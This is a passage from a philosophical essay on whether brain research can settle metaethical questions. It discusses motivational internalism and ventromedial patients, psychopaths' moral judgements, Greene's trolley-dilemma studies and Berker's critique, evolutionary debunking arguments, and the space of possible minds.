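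Nolan (2017), in *Methodological Naturalism in Metaethics*, gives a way to isolate the moral question that scientific findings leave open. Let D be a full description, without moral words, of what the brother did, including everything that happened in his brain. Two people can accept D and still disagree about whether, if D is true, he did wrong. Neuroscientists can add detail to D, but that does not by itself settle the disagreement. Katz thinks that pleasure and pain give people reasons with some objective standing. If he is right, discoveries about pleasure will often matter to what people should do. But as Nolan points out, the science of pleasure and pain is unlikely to show that hedonism is the correct moral theory.

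Nolan also warns against mistaking altruism for morality. An official who takes a personal risk to get his cousin a job acts altruistically but corruptly. Brain researchers have a similar problem, because they cannot find the moral judgements in a scan without first deciding which judgements are moral. Greene and Young (2020) accept this and describe their field as the study of how the brain's core systems handle problems that people call "moral" for reasons that have nothing to do with neuroscience.

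Someone can accept all this and still want metaethics to be scientific. Nolan's example is the Cornell realists, philosophers who argue for moral facts as doctors argued for bacteria, by claiming that the best explanation of what we observe includes them. One of them, Nicholas Sturgeon, suggested that a rescue mission might have failed because its leader was "no damned good". One can fairly question whether that explanation is better than one without moral words, but the evidence would come from history and ordinary observation. Metaethics could therefore borrow its methods from the sciences without making much use of brain science.

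### Patients who seem to know better

Brain research looks more promising on the question of whether someone could judge an act right and be wholly indifferent to doing it. Motivational internalists think this is impossible, because judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Externalists think the motivation is usual but not guaranteed. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *moral judgment and motivation* explains, even strong internalists allow self-interest to override the motivation. On their view, a man who thinks he ought to help a friend move house may still invent a prior engagement, but he must have some motivation to help.

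Internalism matters in metaethics because it supports views like Gibbard's. Many philosophers hold that a belief alone never moves anyone to act. A man who believes there is beer in the fridge will get up only if he also wants a beer. If moral judgements always motivate and beliefs alone never do, moral judgements must be more than beliefs, and Gibbard's plans are a natural candidate.

Internalists claim that if someone believes it is right to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, then they are motivated to act that way in those circumstances. Adina Roskies argued in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003) that the evidence refutes this claim unless internalists weaken it until it is no longer interesting.

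Her evidence came from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle of the frontal lobes. The patient she relied on most, known as EVR, was a successful accountant and family man until surgeons removed a tumour from this region when he was 35. Afterwards he still scored well on intelligence tests, but he lost a series of jobs, went bankrupt after a bad business venture and divorced twice. When the neurologists Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio gave him standard problems in moral reasoning, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, his answers showed no deficit.

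The evidence about motivation came partly from this conduct and partly from measurements of sweating. When something arouses a person, the sweat glands in their hands become more active and the skin conducts electricity better, which electrodes can detect within a few seconds. Damasio and his colleagues showed disturbing or otherwise emotionally charged pictures to patients with this injury and to healthy people. The healthy people's skin conductance rose, but the patients' hardly changed. The patients' skin did respond to simpler stimuli like a loud noise, so their sweat glands were working.

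Roskies inferred that the patients still had moral beliefs but that these no longer motivated them. If so, the link between moral belief and motivation is not necessary, because it depends on a pathway in the brain that injury can cut. She called the patients "walking counterexamples" to internalism.

The skin measurements are the weakest part of this case. They show how aroused a person is but not what they are inclined to do, since fear, lust and a wish to help can all make the hands sweat. And nobody in the picture experiment had to decide what they ought to do. Yang, in *Normative Judgement, Normative Motivation and the Case of VM Patient*, also thinks that skin conductance is probably the wrong measure of motivation, and doubts that the experiments can ensure the patients' judgements are sincere.

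Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine made a broader reply in the same 2008 collection as Joyce. They thought hardly anyone held the unqualified thesis that Roskies attacked. They proposed instead that, other things being equal, a person is motivated when she judges that she herself ought to do something in a situation she believes she is in. EVR's interview did not test this, because he was judging what other people should do in stories. They also argued that a general difficulty with making decisions could explain his behaviour. This is plausible, because EVR also struggled with non-moral decisions. He could spend hours comparing menus and seating plans to choose a restaurant.

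In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio reports a remark that also fits their reply. A patient he calls Elliot listed many sensible ways to deal with an imagined social problem, then added that he still wouldn't know what to do. If Elliot's response was typical, such patients may know which considerations count but never reach a verdict about their own case. An internalist would not expect them to be motivated by a verdict they had not reached.

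Roskies answered that "other things being equal" makes the thesis so permissive that it has very little content. She also denied that a counterexample must be someone who has lost only moral motivation. She is right about the logic, because a man who judges that he ought to help and has no motivation to do so refutes the strong thesis even if he has also lost interest in food. But a broad impairment makes it harder to tell what has gone wrong. EVR might have had some motive to do the right thing and failed to turn it into a decision, just as he presumably wanted dinner while he compared restaurants.

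### Do the patients have moral beliefs?

Another critic, Michael Cholbi, accepted that the patients reason normally and have no motivation, but he denied that they believe what they say. He suggested that they may only be able to reason hypothetically, from "if enslaving people is wrong" to "then so is selling them". Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, replied that this would not let them answer the plain question "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" To answer that, they would also have to accept that slavery is wrong, and they give the same answer as everyone else.

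Her reply works against Cholbi, but people can also get the answer right by knowing what others think. An atheist who grew up among Catholics, for example, can correctly say that skipping Mass is a sin. Philosophers call this using a word in inverted commas. Cholbi had conceded that the patients were not using moral words in this way, but other internalists don't have to.

Roskies also proposed a model in which people need the damaged region to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or apply them. She compared the patients to people with damage to the hippocampus, who form few new memories of facts and events but can still remember their lives before the injury. Nobody doubts that those people believe what they remember. So when someone injured as an adult gives an ordinary moral opinion, we should accept that they believe it, even if they don't act on it.

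The model implies that injuries in childhood should harm moral judgement more than injuries in adulthood, and there is some support for that. Taber-Thomas and Asp led a study of patients injured before adulthood, who made abnormally self-interested moral judgements.

But damage in adulthood may not leave moral judgement intact either. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex impairs judgment of harmful intent*, found that patients were unusually lenient towards people who tried to harm someone and failed. So Roskies cannot assume that such patients have exactly the same moral beliefs as before. They might still have enough for her argument, because internalists think that any sincere moral judgement motivates, even an eccentric one. *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017) offers internalists a different reply by suggesting that the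 injury may weaken the judgements themselves. A weak conviction that one ought to keep a promise would then come with a weak motive to keep it, as internalists would expect.

### Could any patient refute internalism?

The philosopher Michael Smith, who commented on Kennett and Fine's paper, includes the exception in the thesis. On his version, it is a conceptual truth that anyone who judges that she morally ought to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. EVR is not a counterexample to this version, since he managed his own affairs disastrously and was plausibly irrational by any standard.

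Perring (2010), in a review of *Moral Psychology (vol. 3)*, reports that Smith thought empirical evidence could not disprove internalism, because internalism is about a conceptually necessary connection. That reason seems insufficient. A necessary connection has no exceptions, so one real person who made a moral judgement, was rational and had no motivation to act on it would refute Smith's thesis. But evidence cannot show that a given person fits this description. Similarly, interviewing bachelors will never reveal a married one, because anyone who was married would not count as a bachelor.

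So the thesis is testable only if internalists say in advance what counts as a moral judgement and what counts as being irrational. If "irrational" just means "unmoved by one's own moral judgements", Smith's version is true by definition and we learn nothing about motivation from it. But as Zarpentine explains, Smith held that a fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and deliberates correctly, which includes trying to organise her desires into a system she can justify, by something like reflective equilibrium. This standard does not refer to morality. A person who seemed to meet it and still cared nothing for others would be a real problem for Smith, because he thinks the desires of fully rational people would converge.

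But since nobody has all the relevant true beliefs, an internalist can always find some way in which an indifferent person falls short. To keep the thesis from being empty, the internalist should have to show that this shortcoming explains the indifference. This is fairly easy with EVR. It would be much harder with a woman who planned her career well, kept her long-term interests in view, and agreed that she ought not to cheat her business partner, yet felt no reluctance to do it.

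According to Perring, Kennett and Fine also hold that we would have good reason to think an analysis of moral judgement wrong if it implied that very few people ever make moral judgements. Facts about how people talk and act can thus count against a definition without conclusively refuting it. Shaun Nichols tried to collect such facts by asking ordinary people about characters who know that an act is wrong and do not care. Many accepted that there could be such people, which suggests that the everyday concept of moral judgement is not internalist. Joyce answered that such intuitions vary a great deal with the context of the question.

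### Psychopaths and school rules

Psychopaths may be better candidates than EVR, since they are notorious for lacking guilt and some pursue their own interests competently. But they may only repeat moral claims without understanding them.

Psychologists have often tested this understanding with a task developed for children. The experimenter describes one child who hits another and one who talks in class without permission, then asks whether each act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Most children, even three- and four-year-olds, answer that talking would then be fine but hitting would still be wrong. They treat the rule against hitting as independent of authority, which many psychologists take as a sign that they grasp the difference between morality and convention.

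James Blair gave this task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in *A cognitive developmental approach to morality* (1995). Only the other offenders distinguished moral rules from conventions. Blair had expected the psychopaths to treat moral rules as mere conventions, but they treated conventions as moral rules, insisting that talking in class would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. They also referred less often than the other offenders to the victim's suffering when explaining why an act was wrong.

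Blair suggested that the psychopaths wanted to show how thoroughly they had reformed. If so, their answers are poor evidence of what they understood. A man who knows that talking in class is trivial may still condemn it if he thinks a stern answer will help him get released.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl therefore changed the design in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012). They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them that people had judged half of the acts wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to identify that half. Calling every act morally wrong no longer helped, because it would guarantee mistakes. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but some components of the score did, and so did intelligence.

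This removes most of the support that Blair's experiment gave to internalists. It does not give externalists their counterexample, because the new instructions invited prisoners to work out what other people had said. An observant prisoner who was indifferent to morality and used moral words only in inverted commas could do that well. Blair's design has the opposite fault, because a liar can fail it on purpose.

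A later analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld (2018) pooled many studies and found only small links between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgement. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, a post on a philosophy blog, nevertheless maintains that psychopaths can state moral rules but do not appreciate them, and that they use moral language to manipulate others or to appear to conform. That may be true, and it may be a good reason to excuse them. But it would be a circular argument for internalism if the only evidence that psychopaths fail to appreciate the rules were that the rules do not motivate them. Internalists need other evidence that psychopaths lack this understanding, such as an inability to apply a rule to a new kind of case.

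### Are emotions part of the judgement?

The philosopher Jesse Prinz is much more optimistic than Joyce, and thinks data can decide between rationalism and sentimentalism. His version of sentimentalism holds that emotions are components of moral judgements. On his account, a person who values honesty is disposed to feel angry at other people's lies and guilty about her own. When she judges a particular lie to be wrong, the anger or guilt she feels is part of the judgement.

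Prinz began with a small survey of students. One group read about Fred, who insists that smoking marijuana is morally acceptable but feels disgusted when his friends do it and ashamed when he does it himself. About 68 per cent thought that Fred really believes it is wrong. Another group read about Frank, who insists that smoking marijuana is wrong but has no such feelings, even after smoking it himself. About 90 per cent thought that Frank really finds it acceptable. These results suggest the opposite of Nichols's, and this disagreement supports Joyce's complaint about context.

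Prinz did not rely much on the survey, since people can be wrong about what a moral judgement is. He also appealed to dozens of imaging studies, and said that every one he knew of found more activity in regions associated with emotion during moral decisions than during other decisions. He admitted that this shows only a correlation. A smoker might work out from the statistics that cigarettes are dangerous and then feel anxious whenever he sees one. A scanner would pick up the anxiety, even though the smoker reached his conclusion by reasoning.

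To show that emotions influence moral judgements, researchers have to change people's emotions and see whether their judgements change too. Prinz and his colleagues Kendall Eskine and Natalie Kacinik did this in 2011 by giving people a sweet drink, a bitter one or water. Those who had the bitter drink judged various misdeeds more harshly. But the experiment had only 57 subjects. In 2020, Eric Ghelfi and colleagues published a replication by eleven teams with 1,137 subjects in total. The effects were smaller than in the original, some went in the opposite direction, and none was clearly different from zero.

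Other ways of provoking emotion may work better, but even a reliable effect would not show, as Prinz wanted, that emotion is part of moral judgement. If hungry judges gave longer sentences, hunger would cause the sentences without being part of them. Prinz therefore needed evidence that moral judgement disappears when emotion does. He cited psychopaths, who lack guilt and, he thought, fail to see what is wrong with their actions, and people with Huntington's disease, which impairs disgust and sometimes goes with deviant sexual behaviour. He acknowledged that no known condition removes all emotion while leaving a person otherwise able to function.

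The evidence about psychopaths is no firmer here than it was for internalism. The behaviour of people with Huntington's disease is also hard to interpret, because the disease may weaken their self-control so that they do what they think is wrong. EVR gave ordinary moral answers after his injury, but Prinz could reply that such patients still have strong emotions, especially when they are seeking rewards. He also said that he might class any unemotional moral judgements found in unusual conditions as a different kind of thing, and keep his theory for ordinary ones. That puts him in a position like Smith's, because he would be reclassifying an apparent counterexample as something else.

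Prinz also argued from experience that someone who is outraged by a killing can wonder whether it was really wrong, but not whether she regards it as wrong. I'm not sure this is true of guilt. People who leave a strict religion often feel guilty for years about working on the sabbath, and describe the guilt as a habit they have not shaken off. They seem to know that they no longer regard it as wrong. Nearly a third of Prinz's own subjects took that view of Fred.

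The research makes it hard to believe that ordinary people usually reach their moral opinions without emotion. But Joyce's point still stands, because an emotion that regularly accompanies a judgement may be a cause, an effect or a component of it, and these possibilities can produce the same scan. In *Reconsidering Moral Realism and Unrealism in Light of Cognitive Neuroscience Findings*, a study of Joyce's view, Ebadaty and Fazeli (2025) similarly conclude that the results neither support sentimentalism nor seriously harm rationalism.

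### Facts, preferences and the scanner

A few researchers have used brain scanners to study metaethical opinions directly. In *Examining Overlap in Behavioral and Neural Representations of Morals, Facts, and Preferences* (2017), Jordan Theriault and colleagues asked people how much various moral claims resembled statements of fact and how much they resembled preferences. Earlier work had suggested that most people are objectivists, meaning they treat moral claims as similar to facts, but Theriault's subjects rated moral claims as more like preferences.

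In the brain recordings, moral claims and preferences also produced similar activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about other people. The researchers found no activity that moral claims shared with factual ones. In a further analysis published in 2020, the team compared moral claims with one another. The more objective a claim seemed to people, the less activity it produced in the network of regions used to think about other minds.

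This matters to anyone who wants to know how people represent moral claims, and it is awkward for philosophers who defend moral facts on the ground that everybody already believes in them. The 2020 analysis also suggests that people may not represent all moral claims the same way, since they seem to treat some as more objective than others. That would be a problem for any theory on which all moral language works the same way.

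This overlap does not establish that moral claims are only preferences. Theriault and colleagues explained it by proposing that moral claims and preferences both lead people to think about what is going on in someone's mind. Plenty of factual claims would do that too, such as "Caesar did not expect Brutus to betray him," which is either true or false. Even if everyone regarded morality as a matter of taste, they could be mistaken, as people have been about whether whales are fish.

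## Can brain research discredit some moral judgements?

If people can be mistaken about morality, it would help to know which of their moral judgements to distrust. Some philosophers think we can find out by looking at what causes the judgements. They use debunking arguments, in which a belief loses its support once someone learns what caused it. For example, a woman who is sure that her train leaves at nine loses her reason to think so when she notices that she read last year's timetable, although the train may still leave at nine. The best-known attempt to debunk moral judgements with brain scans started from two imaginary accidents.

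### The switch and the footbridge

A runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the switch dilemma, someone can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people think it acceptable to turn the trolley but not to push the stranger, though each act kills one person and saves five.

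Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made these cases famous, and philosophers have since looked for a principle that justifies treating them differently. One candidate is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means to save the others. But in another version of the case, the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley will still kill the five unless it hits the person on the side track and stops. Turning the trolley then also uses a person as a means, yet most people still approve of it.

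Joshua Greene, a philosopher who became a psychologist, asked instead what goes on in people's heads. According to his dual-process theory, two kinds of mental process compete. The thought of pushing a man to his death triggers an alarm-like emotional response, which leads people to the deontological judgement that one must not do it. When people don't have this response, or override it, they weigh harms and benefits and reach the consequentialist judgement that it is better to save five. Philosophers have more often associated duty with reason and concern for consequences with feeling, and Greene's theory reverses this.

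### What the scanner recorded

*An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene and colleagues, 2001) reports two runs of an experiment, each with nine students. Each student lay in a scanner and considered 60 dilemmas, judging in each whether an act was appropriate. Some dilemmas had nothing to do with morality, such as whether to take a bus or a train. The researchers called a moral dilemma "personal" if the act was likely to cause serious bodily harm to particular people and did not merely deflect an existing threat onto them. Pushing the stranger and taking one person's organs to save five others are personal, while turning the trolley and keeping the money from a lost wallet are impersonal.

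Personal dilemmas produced more activity in the medial frontal, posterior cingulate and angular gyri, which earlier studies had linked with emotion, and less in parietal areas linked with working memory. But this comparison is between kinds of dilemma, so it does not show that emotion makes people answer no.

The researchers tried to close the gap with response times. People are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green, because they have to resist reading the word. Similarly, people who approve of pushing the stranger should be slow to answer, because they have to resist the alarm. In personal dilemmas, people took 6.8 seconds on average to answer "appropriate" and 5.0 seconds to answer "inappropriate". There was no significant difference in the other dilemmas.

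Selim Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, explains why these averages mislead. In one of the personal dilemmas, a young architect could push a hated boss off a building, and nearly everyone quickly said no to such cases. Suppose ten people face one hard dilemma and one easy one. On the hard one, five say yes and five say no, and all of them take 7 seconds. On the easy one, all ten say no in 4 seconds. The average yes then takes 7 seconds and the average no takes 5, even though yes and no answers to the hard dilemma took equally long. Jonathan McGuire and three colleagues reanalysed the 2001 data in 2009, and Berker reports that their results disconfirmed the prediction. Greene's group had already conceded that the difference disappeared without cases like the architect's.

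The sorting of the dilemmas was also doubtful. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify them. A majority saw a choice between a deontological and a consequentialist option in only 5 of 19 personal dilemmas, and in 10 of 22 impersonal ones.

A larger study from 2004, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, compared people's answers as well as the dilemmas. When people approved of the harmful act in a difficult personal dilemma, they had more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is associated with abstract reasoning, as the theory predicts. But they also had more activity in the posterior cingulate, which the 2001 study had classified as an emotional area.

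### Evidence from injuries and behaviour

Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave Greene's dilemmas to six patients with ventromedial damage, the injury on which Roskies based her case against internalism. The patients approved of harmful acts in personal dilemmas more often than healthy people did. This is better evidence than a scan because it suggests that the region affects the judgement rather than merely being active during it. Critics replied that the injuries extended into part of the dorsolateral cortex, so the patients had lost more than emotional processing.

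Another group of patients fits the theory less well. Jack van Honk and colleagues (2022) tested five people with damage to the basolateral amygdala, part of a structure that neuroscientists usually associate with emotion. These patients refused to sacrifice one person even to save thousands. If emotion mainly causes people to refuse, losing some of it should have made the patients more willing.

By 2009, Greene's team had replaced the "personal" category with "personal force", which is present when the agent's own muscles supply the force that hits the victim. In their experiment, 31 per cent of people approved of pushing the stranger by hand, but 63 per cent approved of dropping him through a trapdoor by remote control. Berker noticed that many of those who disapproved had not accepted that the sacrifice was certain to save the five, which might explain part of the pattern. The effect is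 robust, however. Bence Bago and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiments with some 27,000 people in 45 countries and found it in Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. In the West, personal force also mattered more when the agent used the victim's death as a means, but the evidence for this elsewhere was inconclusive.

Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, argue that ordinary trolley experiments can't reveal why people refuse. Someone might reject pushing the stranger out of respect for a rule, or from indifference to the five, or because they dislike acting at all. The two use a model with three numbers between 0 and 1: C for sensitivity to consequences, N for sensitivity to moral norms and I for a general preference for doing nothing. When a norm forbids an act whose benefits exceed its costs, the chance that a person approves is

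C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I).

When the costs exceed the benefits, the first C drops out. Suppose that C starts at 0.4, and N and I at 0.5.

| | Approve when benefits exceed costs | Approve when costs exceed benefits |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 55% | 15% |
| C falls to 0.3 | 47.5% | 17.5% |
| I rises to 0.75 | 47.5% | 7.5% |

A trolley experiment measures only the middle column, where caring less about consequences looks the same as being more reluctant to act. Gawronski's group therefore used both kinds of dilemma and added others in which a norm requires people to act. When people had to do a second mental task at the same time, they approved of fewer harmful trade-offs, as the dual-process theory predicts. But they did so because they were more reluctant to act, and their sensitivity to consequences did not change. More personal dilemmas also made people more reluctant to act,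 and less rather than more sensitive to norms.

Greene could reply that reluctance to act is the emotional alarm. Dale and Gawronski answer that a good mood, which should quieten the alarm, made people less sensitive to norms but did not change their reluctance to act. Greene would then have to link emotion with reluctance in one experiment and with norms in another.

Bago and Wim De Neys found in 2019 that most people who approved of a sacrifice after thinking about it had already approved when they had to answer at once. Greene accepted in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) that the dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. He still thinks there are two distinct processes, mostly because of the studies of brain injuries, but says his theory needs revision. The findings from Van Honk's patients suggest that the revision may have to be substantial.

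### From causes to distrust

The 2001 paper described its conclusion as "descriptive rather than prescriptive". Greene and the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer later went further, and argued that judgements against harmful trade-offs deserve less trust. Berker sets out their main argument roughly like this:

1. The emotional process behind deontological judgements responds to whether a harm is personal.
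2. Whether a harm is personal is morally irrelevant.
3. So this process responds to something morally irrelevant.
4. So deontological judgements, unlike consequentialist ones, carry no weight.

According to Dale and Gawronski, Greene accepted this summary in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010). Singer supported the claim of irrelevance by asking why it should matter that a killer used a method available a million years ago rather than one invented in the last two centuries.

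Berker doubts every step. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagined five people sitting on a giant revolving tray in the trolley's path. Someone can save them by pushing the tray round, but it will crush a bystander. This counts as a personal harm under the 2001 criteria, yet Kamm judges it permissible. It is also not obvious that the criteria pick out something morally irrelevant. It may well matter whether a person starts a new threat or diverts an old one, though distance from the victim seems not to matter. And even if deontological judgements do respond to something irrelevant, consequentialist ones may fail to respond to something relevant. A deontologist could say that people who make consequentialist judgements treat the six people as containers of well-being and ignore that each has a separate life to lose.

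His main objection is that the argument does not need the scans. If we delete the word "emotional" from the first premise, the argument is just as strong. It depends on which features of a situation people respond to and on whether those features matter morally, and we have to judge the second point by reflection, without experiments.

Berker thinks the other ways of keeping neuroscience in the argument are worse. Showing that emotion produced a judgement doesn't discredit it, because emotions may help people notice what matters. We also can't assume that the emotional response is an unreliable rule of thumb, because there is no agreed list of right answers in ethics to check it against.

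Berker allows that scans can provide hints. Suppose a brain region that is active whenever people commit a certain logical error is also active when they make a certain moral judgement. A philosopher could then check whether the judgement involves the same error. If it does, the error, not the scan, discredits the judgement. If the philosopher finds no connection, Berker would still trust the judgement.

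This seems a little too strict. If the region had been active during a thousand errors and never during sound reasoning, activity there would give someone with a tentative opinion some reason to hold it less firmly, even before they found a mistake. But we know of no region with such a record, and to establish one, researchers would already need to know which answers were errors.

### Unfamiliar problems

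Greene gave a fuller answer in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014, reprinted 2015), which includes a more modest version of the earlier argument. Experiments show that personal force affects people's judgements about trolley cases. Nearly everyone agrees that it should not, so at least some of these judgements are unreliable. Dale and Gawronski accept this reasoning but point out, as Greene acknowledged, that it does not show which judgements are mistaken. People may be too reluctant to push the stranger because it requires personal force, or too willing to turn the trolley because it doesn't.

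Greene needed a more general argument to decide between these possibilities. In a 2013 talk, he compared the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are emotional reactions, which are efficient but inflexible. The manual mode is explicit reasoning, which is slower but can handle any problem. An automatic reaction can be reliable only if genes, culture or personal experience have adapted it to the kind of problem at hand. Otherwise, it would be right only by luck. Greene calls problems for which we lack such adapted reactions unfamiliar, and his examples include climate change and global poverty. If deontological judgements are automatic and consequentialist ones come from the manual mode, people should trust the consequentialist ones more on unfamiliar problems.

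It is hard to tell which problems are unfamiliar. Climate change is new, but people have argued for thousands of years about who should pay for damage. Greene proposed disagreement as a sign that a problem is unfamiliar. If two people accept the same facts and still disagree about what to do, at least one has a misleading intuition, so both should be wary. This is sensible advice, but it applies to utilitarians as much as to anyone else.

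Reasoning also needs starting assumptions. A person who compares five deaths with one must already think that deaths are bad and that their badness adds up. Alon Harel objects in *On the Irrelevance of Neuroscience to Moral Theory* that consequentialist theories depend on intuitions too, since people judge them partly by whether their practical advice is intuitively plausible.

The two parts of Greene's answer need different evidence. Researchers found that personal force matters just by asking people about pushing and about trapdoors. The general argument also requires a claim about which processes produce which judgements, and evidence from brain injuries is useful for that. But a psychologist could test much of that claim by changing the stakes, the time available or the subject's mood, as Gawronski's group did.

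The most interesting use of brain research here builds on models of learning. In 2013, Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett separately proposed that some moral reactions come from a system much like temporal difference learning, which assigns a value to an act based on how similar acts turned out before. Pushing people has usually led to injury and punishment, so the thought of pushing someone feels bad even when it would save five people. Similarly, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food may keep pressing it for a while after the food has made it ill. If this is right, it partly explains why the reaction persists, without requiring us to start from a list of morally irrelevant factors.

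It still does not follow that the reaction is a mistake. The rat's habit is a mistake because the rat no longer wants the food. The reluctance to push the stranger is a mistake in the same way only if people avoid pushing solely for the sake of the results. A deontologist denies this, and she can accept the whole account of how she learned not to push people while holding that what she learned is true.

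### Evolution and moral realism

Greene and Singer also appealed to evolution. They argued that our ancestors could hurt one another only at close range, so it is unsurprising that close-range violence alarms us. Berker replies that whatever capacity produces consequentialist judgements also evolved, so evolutionary history gives no reason to favour one kind of judgement over the other.

Sharon Street made the wider argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argued against realism, the view that some things are good or right independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Nearly everybody believes that parents have reason to look after their children. Ancestors who believed this had more surviving children, so natural selection helps explain why the belief is so common. Street asked realists how natural selection is related to the independent facts about value.

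If realists answer that there is no relation, then it would be an astonishing coincidence for selection to have led people to the truth. If they answer that selection favoured people who could detect these facts, they are offering a scientific hypothesis that Street thinks is a poor one. We can't easily explain why it helped our ancestors to believe in a cliff edge without mentioning the cliff. But we can explain why it helped them to value their children without supposing that the children had value in themselves, because parents with that attitude fed and protected their children.

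Street rejects realism rather than conclude that parents should stop caring. She holds that value depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things. Joyce starts from similar premises but concludes that moral beliefs are unjustified.

The realist David Enoch replied in 2010 that selection might connect people's beliefs with the facts indirectly. Natural selection leads creatures to value what helps them survive, so if survival is usually good, their beliefs about value will often be true, even though the facts did not cause those beliefs. Enoch assumes a claim about value in order to defend such claims, but he can answer that nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without relying on something they have seen. That is a fair point, but people can at least use eyesight to find its errors. They have discovered by looking carefully that they misjudge colours at dusk. By contrast, a creature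 that had evolved to value something dreadful could use Enoch's argument to reassure itself just as well as we can.

Kahane set out the general form of these arguments in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). The premises are that some process explains a belief and that this process does not track the truth about the belief's subject. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. Kahane doubted that the evolutionary version could be limited to a few moral beliefs. Natural selection explains very well why creatures think their own pain is bad, and utilitarians need that belief as much as anyone. If an evolutionary origin discredits the reluctance to push the stranger, it seems to discredit the concern for the five as well.

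Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer answered in 2012 that the objection does not apply to at least one principle. Natural selection favours concern for oneself and one's relatives, so it does not explain the belief that everyone's good matters equally. They may be right, but this principle does not specify what anyone's good consists of. To apply it to the trolley problem, people must also believe that dying or suffering is bad.

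None of these arguments depends on brain scans. Street's argument relies on the claim that selection has strongly influenced what people value, and evidence for that can come from the behaviour of people and other animals.

### The axioms of choice

Berker predicted that somebody would eventually scan people while they thought about Newcomb's problem, find two competing systems and advise us to ignore one of them. Benedetto De Martino and colleagues had already come close to this in 2006, with simpler choices. They scanned 20 people who started with £50 and could gamble or accept a sure amount. People gambled 43 per cent of the time when the sure option was to "keep £20", and 62 per cent when it was to "lose £30". The amygdala was more active when people took the sure option worded as "keep" or gambled when it was worded as "lose".

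Keeping £20 out of £50 is the same as losing £30, so anyone whose answer depends on the wording has made a mistake somewhere. We can see this from their choices without scanning their brains, and neither the choices nor the scans show whether they ought to gamble. Greene's argument about personal force has the same limitation, and so would an argument from Savage's reversal over Allais's gambles.

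Street's argument also applies to rationality, since it concerns reasons of every kind. Natural selection has presumably shaped how people feel about risk, but not necessarily in ways that obey the axioms. Suppose a desert plant can produce two kinds of seed. A safe seed leaves 1.5 descendants on average, whatever the rainfall, while a risky one leaves four or none, with equal chances. If the risky seeds succeed or fail independently, their line doubles every year and outgrows the safe one. But if they all depend on the same rainfall, the first dry year wipes them out. Each risky seed has the same chances in both cases, yet selection favours risky seeds in the first and safe seeds in the second. The economist Arthur Robson showed in 1996 how shared risks of this kind could lead to preferences that violate expected utility.

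A defender of Savage might use this to debunk the feelings that conflict with the sure-thing principle, suggesting that people are cautious about Allais's gambles only because their ancestors faced droughts together. But the principle's appeal has causes too, such as schooling in probability or a liking for tidy rules. We would need to know which causes mislead people, and that already requires a view about which preferences are rational.

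The case for transitivity is less vulnerable, because it also rests on the money pump that cost the collector $30. A sceptic could object that selection would have made creatures dislike losses whether or not losses gave them any reason to act. Even then, the dealer's scheme shows that someone with the collector's preferences can lose money for nothing, however she came to care about it.

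## Are human minds atypical, and does it matter?

The fourth premise of the argument against neuroscience is that human brains are an unusual case. An octopus or a robot with the collector's circular preferences could also lose $30 to a dealer if it paid for swaps, but only creatures with a certain history would have feelings about risk that come from shared droughts. The premise relies on this kind of contrast. But "unusual" can mean rare among the minds that could exist or among those that will exist, and someone could accept one claim and reject the other.

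### Two ways to be a minority

In "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" (1984), the philosopher Aaron Sloman wanted to replace the question of whether something has a mind with a survey of the many designs a mind could have. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, describes this space as including the minds of animals on Earth, any extraterrestrial minds, kinds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone could build.

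Yudkowsky's essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* places all humans within a tiny dot on a map of possible minds, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much from one another. He wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, and concluded that people should avoid generalising about all minds. A trillion bits can form two to the trillionth power different strings, so a claim about every mind that such a string could specify has about that many chances to be false.

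This makes humans look very rare, but their rarity depends on how we measure it. If minds are software, as Yampolskiy (2014) assumes in *The Universe of Minds*, there are infinitely many of them. Any finite group, even all the minds that a trillion bits could specify, is then a vanishing fraction of the whole. We could instead give simpler designs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit, so that a design of 1,000 bits counts about a thousand times as much as one of 1,010. The share of humanlike minds would then depend on how short their description can be, which nobody knows.

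Yudkowsky's count of possible minds also doesn't undermine provable claims. There are infinitely many even numbers above 2, and none of them is prime. Savage's theorem is also proved, so it holds however many possible minds there are. For each of his postulates, there are surely possible minds that violate it, but their existence doesn't show that the postulate is bad advice.

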